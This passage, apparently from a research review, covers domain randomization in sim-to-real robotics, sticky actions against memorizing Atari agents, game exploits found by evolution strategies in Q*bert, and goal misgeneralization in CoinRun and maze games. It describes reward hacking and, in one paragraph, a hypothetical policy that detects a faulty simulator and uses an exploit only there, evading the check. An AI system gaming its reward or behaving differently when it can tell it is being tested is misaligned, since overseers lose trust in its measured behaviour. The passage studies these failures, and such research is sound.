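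Changing the tests often is not enough if each candidate faces too few of them. Gordon and Bentley describe an experiment by Miller and Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible input pairs. Circuits evolved on a fixed subset of the pairs failed to generalize, and so did circuits evolved on a new random subset each generation. Gordon and Bentley suggest that little information about earlier subsets carried over between generations. A mutation could spoil the answers to pairs missing from the current subset without lowering the score.

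Thompson instead tested his circuits on all five chips at every evaluation. His test conditions were also related, so a circuit that works at 20°C and 40°C will probably work at 30°C, whereas computing 5 × 6 correctly is much weaker evidence that a circuit will compute 7 × 3 correctly. When Miller and Thomson evolved circuits to calculate square roots, incomplete tests produced some acceptable results, but only when the missing cases affected the least significant digits.

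## Randomized physics compared with more accurate simulators in robotics

Thompson could score his circuits on real chips because each test took a few seconds and broke nothing. Roboticists mostly have to train in simulation. If a policy trained this way fails on the real robot, they can make the simulator more accurate or randomize its physics.

In robotics, making the simulator more accurate is the equivalent of patching single exploits. Engineers can do this by system identification or by training a small neural network to imitate the motors.

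### One training cycle, step by step

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They did little to match the simulator to the arm, and when they sent the same commands to both, the joints followed noticeably different paths. Training repeated this cycle:

1. The program drew a random target for the puck and random values for the simulator's settings, 95 in all.
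2. It ran the policy for 100 actions, or about four seconds. Most settings stayed constant during this trial, but the sensor noise and the exact time between actions changed at every step.
3. At each step, the policy received the target and the positions and speeds of the arm and puck, and chose new angles for the arm's seven joints. It did not receive the values of the settings.
4. A step scored 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 if it wasn't.
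5. The program stored the trial. When it later reused a stored trial, it usually replaced the target with a place the puck had actually reached, which turned a failure into an example of success.
6. It updated the policy with the help of a second network that predicted future scores. This network did receive the settings, since it never had to run on the real arm.

The ranges differ a good deal between projects. The table compares the arm with two other robots. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-fingered hand that the AI company OpenAI trained to turn a block. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that learned to trot and gallop.

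| Setting | Arm | Hand | Minitaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.25 to 4 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Surface friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default | 0.5 to 1.25 (feet) |
| Motor strength or controller gain | 0.5 to 2 times the default | 0.75 to 1.5 times | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Delay | 1 to 8 ms on average, added to each 40 ms step | None or about 80 ms, drawn for each motor | 0 to 40 ms |

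Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur robot apart and weighed its pieces, so they varied mass in simulation by only 20 percent either way. They varied inertia by 50 percent because they had only estimated it from each piece's shape.

Peng and colleagues had measured much less and used wider ranges. They drew each part's mass from 0.25 to 4 times its default on a logarithmic scale, so a part was as likely to weigh less than half its default as more than twice. On a linear scale, more than half of the draws would have exceeded twice the default.

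### Real robots with and without randomization

Peng and colleagues tested several policies on the real arm. Some had a memory, meaning a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The success rates they report correspond to these counts:

| Policy | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| No memory, no randomization | 0 of 10 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 8 of 12 |
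| Memory, everything randomized | 25 of 28 |
| Memory, arm masses fixed | 14 of 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 |
| Memory, time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 3 of 12 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because neither policy had a memory. If the two policies had been equally good, there would have been about a 0.15 percent chance that all eight successes went to the randomized one. The fully randomized policy with a memory also succeeded 91 percent of the time after the team stuck a bag of potato chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

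However, the simulator was inaccurate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that more careful calibration would probably have improved the results. Their experiment shows that randomization can make up for a poor simulator, but not whether correcting the simulator would have worked equally well.

The hand is a better test of this, because Andrychowicz and colleagues calibrated the simulator first. They recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted 264 parameters to match the joint angles as closely as possible. They then randomized many of the settings around the calibrated values. To find out what the randomization contributed, they trained five policies, leaving out different parts of it. They counted how many times in a row each policy turned the block correctly, stopping when it dropped the block, ran out of time or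 reached 50.

| Left out of training | Median on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Random physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Effects missing from the simulator | 2 | 3.5 |
| All of these | 0 | 1.1 |

This is close to a case where a point fix fails and randomization then succeeds. The last row tests more than calibration, though. The missing effects included motor delays and slack in the hand's tendons, and the team had measured the slack, so leaving these effects out also removed a correction. The row without random physics is a cleaner test because that policy trained with the delays and the slack, and its median was still only 2.

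Each row comes from ten trials of a single policy, and the best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50. But the team alternated between policies during testing, so wear on the hand can't explain the differences.

Randomization made an even clearer difference when a network had to interpret camera images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a later OpenAI project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Without random lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, close to the error of about 126 degrees expected from random guessing. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

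### A robot that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies to make the Laikago, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, trot and pace. They did not randomize the simulator's physics, yet both gaits worked on the real robot immediately, and the trotting robot could carry an extra 10 kilograms. An earlier project had randomized the simulator for the same model of robot, but its policies still needed further adaptation on the real machine.

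They traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of how fast the body was moving, including sideways, which the earlier policy had to do without. They also used softer joint controllers. Such a controller calculates the torque on a joint as

torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) − d × joint speed,

where k sets its stiffness and d its damping. They set k to 40, compared with 220 in the earlier project. At 40, a joint stays well short of its target, so the policy in effect uses the target to ask for a certain force. If a foot touches the ground slightly early, the force changes little. A stiff controller insists on the position instead, and a small error in timing can produce a kick.

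When Xie and colleagues raised k to 160 or withheld the body's speed, the policies failed on the real robot, even with mass, inertia, controller gain and delay randomized in training. Adding random sideways pushes during training did not make up for the missing speed estimate either. The successful fix changed what the policy could sense and control, without making the simulator more accurate or more varied.

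Their standard for success was modest, since a robot only had to stay upright for more than ten seconds to pass a test. They tried only one policy per gait on the real robot because they feared damaging it, and they expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping. Still, the result shows that transfer can succeed without randomization and can fail for reasons that randomization won't fix.

Randomization did help with delay. Policies trained without it failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, tolerated 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. The real Laikago's delay was less than 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need this protection, but a robot with a much longer delay would have.

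### Correcting the motors

Minitaur's standard simulator had two errors in how it controlled the robot. It had no delay, so the policy saw the effect of each command instantly. It also chose the force on each motor to satisfy

k × (target angle − next angle) + d × (target speed − next speed) = 0,

where "next" means the value at the end of the time step. A real controller can't know that value and has to use the current one. A simulated motor could therefore stay stable at settings that would make a real one oscillate.

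Tan and colleagues corrected both errors. They measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing how long the movement took to show up in the sensor readings. They also wrote a new motor model. In their first version, torque rose in proportion to current, and the real robot often sank to the ground under a controller that worked in simulation. In real motors, each further increase in current adds less torque, so they revised the model to match.

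They then compared three ways of training controllers to trot. For each, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three that scored best in simulation, and ran each of those three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the uncorrected simulator did badly on the robot, with or without random pushes during training. Controllers trained in the corrected simulator with random pushes did about as well on the robot as in simulation.

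Once the simulator was correct, randomization narrowed the remaining gap. The best results came from combining it with a policy that received only four sensor readings. All nine of those runs covered more than three metres without a fall. The corrections seem to have been essential here and the randomization a useful addition.

The comparison with the uncorrected simulator is limited because random pushes do not change the delay or the motor model, which were the parts that were wrong. Jakobi's rule would have required random delays and random motor behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomized the delay only after they had corrected it.

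Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, faced a harder version of the same problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. A motor drives each joint through a spring, and an existing mathematical model of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters. The researchers spent more than a week tuning a model of this kind, but policies trained with it could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

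They replaced it with a small neural network that predicted each joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target angle, both now and at two moments in the previous 20 milliseconds. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes because twelve identical joints provided data at the same time. On movements from a trained walking policy, the network's typical error was about 1 newton-metre, compared with nearly 6 for a model of a perfect motor. Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot, and one ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 percent faster than ANYmal's previous record.

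All three versions used the same training procedure, which included 30 randomly varied copies of the robot's body. Masses varied by up to 15 percent, and joint positions by up to 2 centimetres. The failed versions therefore used randomization just as the successful one did, but it again varied something other than what was wrong. The successful version replaced a failed fix for that specific problem with a better one.

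Correcting the simulator also helped OpenAI's robot hand. In the original simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand the inner of the two bends first, as in a human finger. No choice of mass or friction could reproduce that. Akkaya and colleagues added simulated tendons and pulleys and recalibrated the joints. In ten trials with each policy on a simplified Rubik's cube, the average number of face rotations on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

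### Inaccurate numbers and outright bugs

A policy that fails on a real robot has not necessarily exploited the simulator. Suppose a simulator makes a robot's motors 20 percent too strong. The simulated robot jumps as its designers intended, but the real one stays on the floor. The policy has overfitted to an inaccurate number, though jumping would work with stronger motors. The invented walker's heel tap is an exploit, because no robot of any weight or strength could draw free energy from a real floor.

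Randomization handles inaccurate numbers more easily than bugs. If the range includes the real motor strength, a policy that jumps well across the whole range will also jump well in reality, and no exploit offers a higher score. If the simulator has a bug, including the real robot in the range isn't enough, because a policy that exploits the bug may still have a higher average score.

These robotics experiments mostly measured overfitting or effects missing from the simulator. Peng and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning tends to exploit a simulator's quirks to do things that are impossible in reality, but they cite earlier research for this and describe no case of their own. Minitaur's uncorrected simulator seems the best candidate because its instant feedback would help any policy, but the simulated robot learned only a slow walk there when Tan and colleagues rewarded speed. The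 faulty motor model may have resisted quick movement, and the robot learned to gallop after they corrected it. If the search had found a source of free energy in the faulty simulator, the robot would have moved faster there.

The success counts are therefore only indirect evidence about exploits like those in Sims's and Cheney's simulators. They show that policies come to depend on the details of a fixed simulator, and that varying those details can remove the dependence. They don't show how often randomization would eliminate an exploit that still increased reward in part of the randomized range.

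### The cost of wide ranges

Randomizing physics over wide ranges can make a policy conservative. Xie and colleagues found that the Laikago robot's top trotting speed was 1.1 metres per second without randomization and 0.9 with it. For their policies without body-speed input, randomization raised the delay they could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, which was longer than the robot's actual delay. But it roughly halved the extra weight they could carry in simulation, even though mass was among the randomized settings.

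Tan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested Minitaur's controllers in simulation across the range of each setting. Controllers trained with randomization scored lower on average but varied less from one test to the next. The tests changed only one setting at a time, so they were milder than the training and may have made these conservative controllers look worse than they were.

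Training also takes longer with randomization. The simulated hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn to turn the block without randomization, and about 100 years to do equally well with full randomization. In real time, this took an hour and a half without randomization and about two days with it. Akkaya and colleagues later found that a new policy took longer to learn when the fixed randomization ranges were wider. They suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, the policy would never start learning.

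Randomizing many settings can still miss an important one. Andrychowicz and colleagues briefly tested the robot hand with a ball, and it managed only a few turns in a row. They suggest this may be partly because they hadn't randomized any settings related to rolling, which matters little for a block.

### Letting the program choose the ranges

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges for the Rubik's cube. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with every setting fixed at its calibrated value and widens the ranges as the policy improves. In about half of the trials, the program picks one setting, fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range, and draws the others at random. After 240 trials at that limit, it averages the successes per trial and moves the limit outwards by a small step if the average is at least 20, or inwards if it is 10 or less.

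They first tested the method on the block. The first three automatic rows in the table show the same policy at different stages, so they differ in training time as well as in range width.

| Ranges | Training time | Median turns on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 13.8 days | 1 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early | 0.6 days | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle | 4.4 days | 2 | 3.2 |
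| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest run | Much longer | 42 | 32.0 |

The comparison at 13.8 days is fair in computing time and training method, but less fair to the hand-chosen ranges, which the team had designed for the previous version of the robot and simulator and didn't adjust afterwards. The 2018 policy also did much worse on the altered hand, with its median falling from 13 to 2. The result may therefore reflect how quickly hand-chosen ranges go out of date as much as how good they can be. This is also a practical argument for the automatic method, because robots change as they wear out and people repair them.

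For the Rubik's cube, a standard program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. A full solution took 43 successful steps. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 steps, and one trained the same amount with automatically chosen ranges averaged 3.8. The largest run with automatic ranges lasted months and produced a policy that averaged 26.8 steps and completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials. By then the project had used roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the team had made many other changes.

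Automatic widening may work poorly against bugs because it adjusts the ranges using only scores from the simulator. Suppose the invented walker starts with a time step of 10 milliseconds and learns the heel tap, which works from 9 to 11 milliseconds. The range widens until it reaches those limits. Beyond them the tap fails, the score drops, and the program narrows the range again, so it settles on the range in which the bug works. Some trials at the limits would still fail and push the policy towards walking, but perhaps not often enough.

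Active Domain Randomization, which Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for simulator settings in which the policy behaves most differently from how it behaves in a reference simulator, and trains more on those. Vuong and colleagues showed in the same year that the choice of randomization ranges strongly affects performance after transfer, and that designers can tune the ranges using scores from the target system.

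BayRn, short for Bayesian domain randomization, tunes the randomization ranges with few real trials. It trains a policy on one set of ranges, tests the policy on the real robot, and fits a statistical model that predicts the real score from the ranges. It then uses the model to choose which ranges to try next. Of these methods, tuning on real scores offers the most protection against exploits, since a trick that works only in the simulator would score poorly on the robot. But every test takes up time on the robot, and a bad policy might break it.

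### Policies that work out the physics for themselves

A policy with a memory can adjust based on how its first movements turn out, while a policy without one has to use the same way of acting for every robot. Results from the real hand suggest that this difference matters a great deal. With full randomization, the policy with a memory reached a median of 13 turns, and two versions without one reached 3.5 and 3. Both kinds learned equally well in a simulator without randomization, so the policies without a memory could do the task and seem to have had trouble only when the physics varied.

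Akkaya and colleagues looked for this kind of adjustment in 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's cube. The policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and eventually about 4 seconds. When they erased its memory mid-trial, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. When they kept its memory but randomized the physics again, the policy slowed down and also became more likely to fail, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

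The researchers also trained small networks to read the policy's memory and predict whether a setting was above or below average. At the start of a trial, the predictions were no better than chance. Within ten seconds, the networks correctly distinguished a large cube from a small one more than 80 percent of the time. They were right about the Rubik's cube's mass only 50 to 60 percent of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

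Randomizing the physics probably helps transfer because the policy can treat the real robot as one more draw from the variations it saw in simulation. The designers don't need to know the exact friction or delay, as long as the policy can detect their effects and has learned how to respond. In effect, the policy does its own system identification on the real robot after training.

The same ability could support a conditional exploit. A policy that can tell a light cube from a heavy one might also tell a faulty simulator from a sound one, and use its exploit only in the faulty one. Akkaya and colleagues also tried to read the length of the time step from the policy's memory, and the invented walker would have to detect that length before tapping its heel. Removing the memory would make such an exploit harder, but the robot hand would have lost most of its performance. Even without a memory,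 a policy can get some information about the simulator from its current sensor readings.

Such an exploit would also mislead automatic widening, which relies on the simulated score to decide when the policy is ready for more variation.

### Comparisons since 2025

More recent work has moved towards correcting the simulator with data from the robot's own attempts. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot they trained to copy athletic movements, such as jumps and one-legged balances, from videos of people. Their initial policy, trained in simulation with basic randomization, followed the movements on the real robot, but not well.

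They recorded the robot's attempts with motion-capture cameras and replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the simulated robot drifted away from the recorded path. A second policy then learned a correction to each command that would bring the two back together. If s is the robot's state, a its command and f the simulator, the corrected simulator calculates

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

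where Δ is the learned correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, Δ learns to reduce the leg commands, and the simulated robot can no longer jump so high either. The team then held Δ fixed, trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator, and put the result on the robot without Δ.

Gao and colleagues report that policies followed the intended movements more closely with their method than with system identification, domain randomization, or a model that learned to correct the simulator's states directly. They tested it on a real robot and by moving policies from one physics simulator to two others. They argue that system identification can adjust only a chosen set of parameters, which may not include the source of the error, and that randomization makes policies too cautious for agile movement.

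The comparison favours correction, but randomization came first and got the robot moving well enough to collect data, and correction then improved on it. The value of randomization would show in the opposite order, if it improved on a simulator that had already been corrected. The corrected policy also benefited from real recordings, which randomization does not use. Further training could also exploit Δ, which is itself a new part of the simulator, especially in movements unlike those recorded, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's policy exploited its imitation of Doom.

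Work on four-legged robots is heading in a similar direction. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, from September 2026, continues the line of research that includes Hwangbo's motor network. It cites a 2025 paper by Miller and colleagues on optimizing the simulator's parameters for Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. The results of Rizvi and Tomar's 2026 pendulum experiment also favoured measurement over randomization. In both the pendulum and humanoid experiments, the researchers could collect data from the target system before the final round of training. A designer who can't do that, or who doesn't know what to measure, has fewer alternatives to randomization.

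## Random actions, starts and levels for game-playing agents

A policy that works only in the simulator will eventually fail on a real robot. Game-playing agents (policies that play computer games) often face no such check because they are trained and tested in the same program. If the program never changes, an agent can score well by learning the program's quirks. Researchers have tried to prevent this by randomizing the agent's actions, its starting position and the levels it plays.

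### The Brute and the Atari games

Much of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. The games differ widely, and nobody wrote them to suit a particular learning method. The agent receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and gets the game's points as its reward.

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so almost every game starts in the same state each time, and the same actions always lead to the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of actions, without responding to the screen.

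They demonstrate this with the Brute, an algorithm some of them wrote to exploit the missing randomness. It stores everything it has tried as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the screens that followed. In an unchanging game, an action taken after a particular sequence has the same result every time, so the Brute only needs to try it once. It adds up the points along each branch, replays the best one, and occasionally takes a random action in case it leads to a better one. It learns nothing that would help if an enemy appeared a second later than usual.

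Machado and his co-workers compared the Brute with two learning methods. DQN trains a neural network to predict, from the screen, how many points each action will eventually bring. Sarsa makes the same kind of prediction from hand-designed image features. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute had the highest score in two of five games, Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with different rules, it had outscored the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

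### Sticky actions

Their remedy was to make the controls slightly unreliable. In each frame, the game carries out

- the action the agent has just chosen, with probability 1 − ς
- the previous action again, with probability ς.

With sticky actions, the game ignores the agent's chosen action on each frame with probability ς, set to 0.25, and repeats the previous action instead. This has little effect on an agent that reacts to the screen. It typically holds each action for about four frames, and the chance that the game ignores all four is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. A memorized plan does much worse, because if it changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

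Replacing some actions with random ones would also disrupt a plan, but it can be unfair to a good player. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and a single wrong hop can send the player off the edge. Sticky actions only repeat what the agent chose, so the agent can protect itself by choosing to do nothing before it lands near the edge.

The table shows average scores over the last 100 games of training, with and without sticky actions.

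| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, normal | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

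With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62 and 100 percent of its score and came last in every game, while Sarsa lost at most 19 percent and DQN at most 11 percent. Sticky actions are therefore a good test for memorized sequences. The experiment provides less evidence about whether they can turn a memorizer into a proper player, because the Brute cannot learn to react.

An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, gives more direct evidence that variation can change what a search produces. They evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games. Networks that evolved in unchanging games did much worse once the games included mild randomness of several kinds. Networks that evolved with some randomness scored lower in the unchanging games but held up better in the altered ones.

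A lower score under sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent had memorized anything, since unreliable controls also make a game harder. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, switched sticky actions on and off for DQN and for Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders, and Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN either way. (They did not rerun the Brute.)

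Sticky actions can also interfere with learning. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human benchmark with sticky actions, but performed worse than without them. Part of its network learned from records of which action it had taken, and these records were wrong whenever the game repeated an old action. The researchers suspect that this explains much of the difference.

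### Random starts and the Q\*bert exploits

An older and still common method randomizes only the start by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, usually up to 30. Machado and his co-workers object that the game is just as predictable afterwards, so methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway the delay has no effect. *First return, then explore* (2020) adds that 30 different starting states make memorization harder but still possible.

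In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used random starts of this kind when training Atari players with an evolution strategy. Their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played one game with each, and averaged the 50 best copies to get the next network, weighting higher-scoring copies more heavily. It repeated this for hours on 400 processors. The algorithm found two exploits in Q\*bert.

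In the first, the player collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the player enough points to regain the lost life, so it could keep doing this.

The second was a bug in the game. The player finished the first level and then hopped around in what looked like a random pattern. For reasons Chrabaszcz and his co-workers did not know, the game then made the platforms blink instead of moving on to the second level, and it awarded the player close to a million points before time ran out.

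The bug exploit still worked with random starts, but not reliably. The finished network scored low in 22 of 30 games, so the bug presumably worked in the other eight. The network still averaged 263,242 points, while the best network from the other two training runs averaged 16,673. A bug worth a million points would beat that lower average if it worked in 1.7 percent of games, even if failed attempts scored nothing.

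The algorithm also judged each copy on a single game, so one lucky game could put a copy at the top of the ranking.

The random starts may hardly have varied the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report 12 sets of 30 Q\*bert games, for their own algorithm and a rival one after different lengths of training. In nine of the 12 sets, every game ended with the same score, so the number of steps spent doing nothing at the start made no difference to those networks' scores.

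Sticky actions would have been a harder test. Machado and his co-workers mention a Q\*bert bug that an agent can trigger with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and cite it as a reason to add randomness throughout the game. It may be the same bug, but neither paper reports whether an agent can still trigger it under sticky actions.

Chrabaszcz and his colleagues don't report how often the extra-life trick worked from different starts. It would probably still work with sticky actions, because the player can watch the enemy and choose when to act. The trick is an objective exploit because it follows from the game's own rules for points and lives.

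### Agents that memorized mazes

An agent can also memorize levels without memorizing a sequence of moves. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 small mazes and tested them on new ones. The agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the highest possible reward was 2.1.

To measure pure memorization, they also made versions in which a coin toss decided whether each object in a training maze was good or bad. Each maze always had the same good and bad objects, but there was no rule to learn, so an agent could do well only by remembering the individual mazes. The table gives the average reward of the best three agents in the simplest type of maze.

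| Training mazes | Normal objects, training | Normal objects, new mazes | Coin-toss objects, training | Coin-toss objects, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal objects, all the agents had perfect training scores, but those trained on 10 mazes had learned almost nothing useful for other mazes. The coin-toss results show that the networks could memorize about 1,000 mazes nearly perfectly.

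Zhang and colleagues then added sticky actions, again with a probability of 0.25, and random starting positions. Training with these raised scores on new mazes a little, but the agents still memorized the coin-toss mazes almost perfectly. The changes also failed to expose the problem when used as a test, because agents that did badly in new mazes kept high scores in their training mazes even with sticky actions, a different starting position, or both. Changing the amount of stickiness barely helped distinguish an agent trained on 10 mazes from one trained on 10,000.

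Sticky actions expose the Brute because it depends on timing. The maze agents depended on the layout of the maze and the position of the good objects, which sticky actions don't change, so an agent that recognizes a maze can still head towards the right object after a wrong step. Zhang and his colleagues therefore recommend testing agents on separate levels, even in games that already contain randomness.

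### How many levels agents need

Programs that generate levels can supply as many as training requires. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. The researchers trained two types of neural network on sets of levels of different sizes and measured how many new levels each trained network could solve.

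| Training levels | New levels solved, smaller network | New levels solved, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 78% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 88% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 98% |

When trained on only 100 levels, both networks solved over 99 percent of them, but their success rate was a third lower in new levels. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to do nearly as well in new levels as in old ones, and the smaller one needed 16,000. Agents needed far more in another game the same team tested, which had random mazes and showed only a small part of each maze. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those but only 87 percent of new ones, and the gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes.

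In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved its results in new levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues tried. This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, but those used a different game and a different kind of randomness. A completely random action disturbs an agent more than a repeated one. Neither kind of randomness was a substitute for more levels.

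Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later extended the approach to 16 games, including CoinRun, in a collection called Procgen (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They found that agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well in new levels as in familiar ones.

Cobbe and colleagues imitated the Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. An agent moved on when it finished a level and went back to the first one when it failed. In most of the games, agents became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game.

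### Moving the coin

CoinRun normally puts the coin at the right end of every level, no matter how many levels it generates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

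Further tests support the idea that the agents had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also used a second network that predicted future reward. Its predictions rose sharply near the end of a level, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them.

The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. Agents that run right also often get the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels still got the coin in 59 percent of levels where the coin was no longer always at the end.

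The fault was in the level generator, which always put the coin in the same place. The score correctly rewarded only the coin. In Jakobi's terms, the coin's position was an implementation aspect, and it stayed fixed across 100,000 different arrangements of monsters.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. Changing 2 percent of the levels made the failure much rarer, and changing more reduced it further. This is striking because the agent had little reward to gain from learning the right goal. With 2 percent of levels changed, an agent that missed the coin in all of them would have scored only 2 percent below a perfect one.

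*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with a different kind of variation. In training, the coin was always somewhere in the last fifth of the level, but the agents also found coins anywhere else. The training levels needed only enough variety to make running to the end unreliable, and did not have to include every position the agents would meet later.

A mouse in a maze game was harder to correct. Langosco and his co-workers placed its cheese in the top-right corner, and the mouse learned to go there whether or not the cheese was present. They then spread the cheese over an increasingly large region around the corner. The mouse improved, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

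In another maze, the goal was a yellow line in a random position, so the mouse couldn't learn to go to a fixed location. At test time the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the mouse went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The researchers had varied the line's position but not its colour. It is debatable whether the mouse was wrong, since nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

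### How much variety changes the goal

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the share of revealing levels more systematically, using three maze games in which an agent could learn a wrong goal. The share of training levels that distinguished this goal from the right one ranged from 0 to 10%, with a comparison run at 100%.

| Game | Wrong goal | Share at which domain randomization taught the right goal |
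|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these three games. Longer training helped slightly in the dish game. Designers seem to have no safe percentage to apply to a new game, and they may not know which levels are revealing.

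Regret-based training, which concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, needed fewer revealing levels. In the corner game, every version worked when 1 percent of the levels were revealing. The most successful version also edited existing levels to make new ones, and a separate program gave it the best possible score in each. It learned the right goal in all three games when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

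Such exact scores are rarely available outside simple mazes. In the game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than plain domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own best result in a level. The revealing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

The results also depended on which edits were allowed. In the main experiments, an edit could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so if the original set contained no revealing levels, the method never had any to train on. When Abdel Sadek and his co-workers allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, the agent could learn the right goal even from such a set, though someone still had to write an editor that could make those edits.

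### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

Generating new levels does not protect against a fault that all the levels share. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders earned reward while they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The program rearranged the world for each game, so memorizing a layout did not help.

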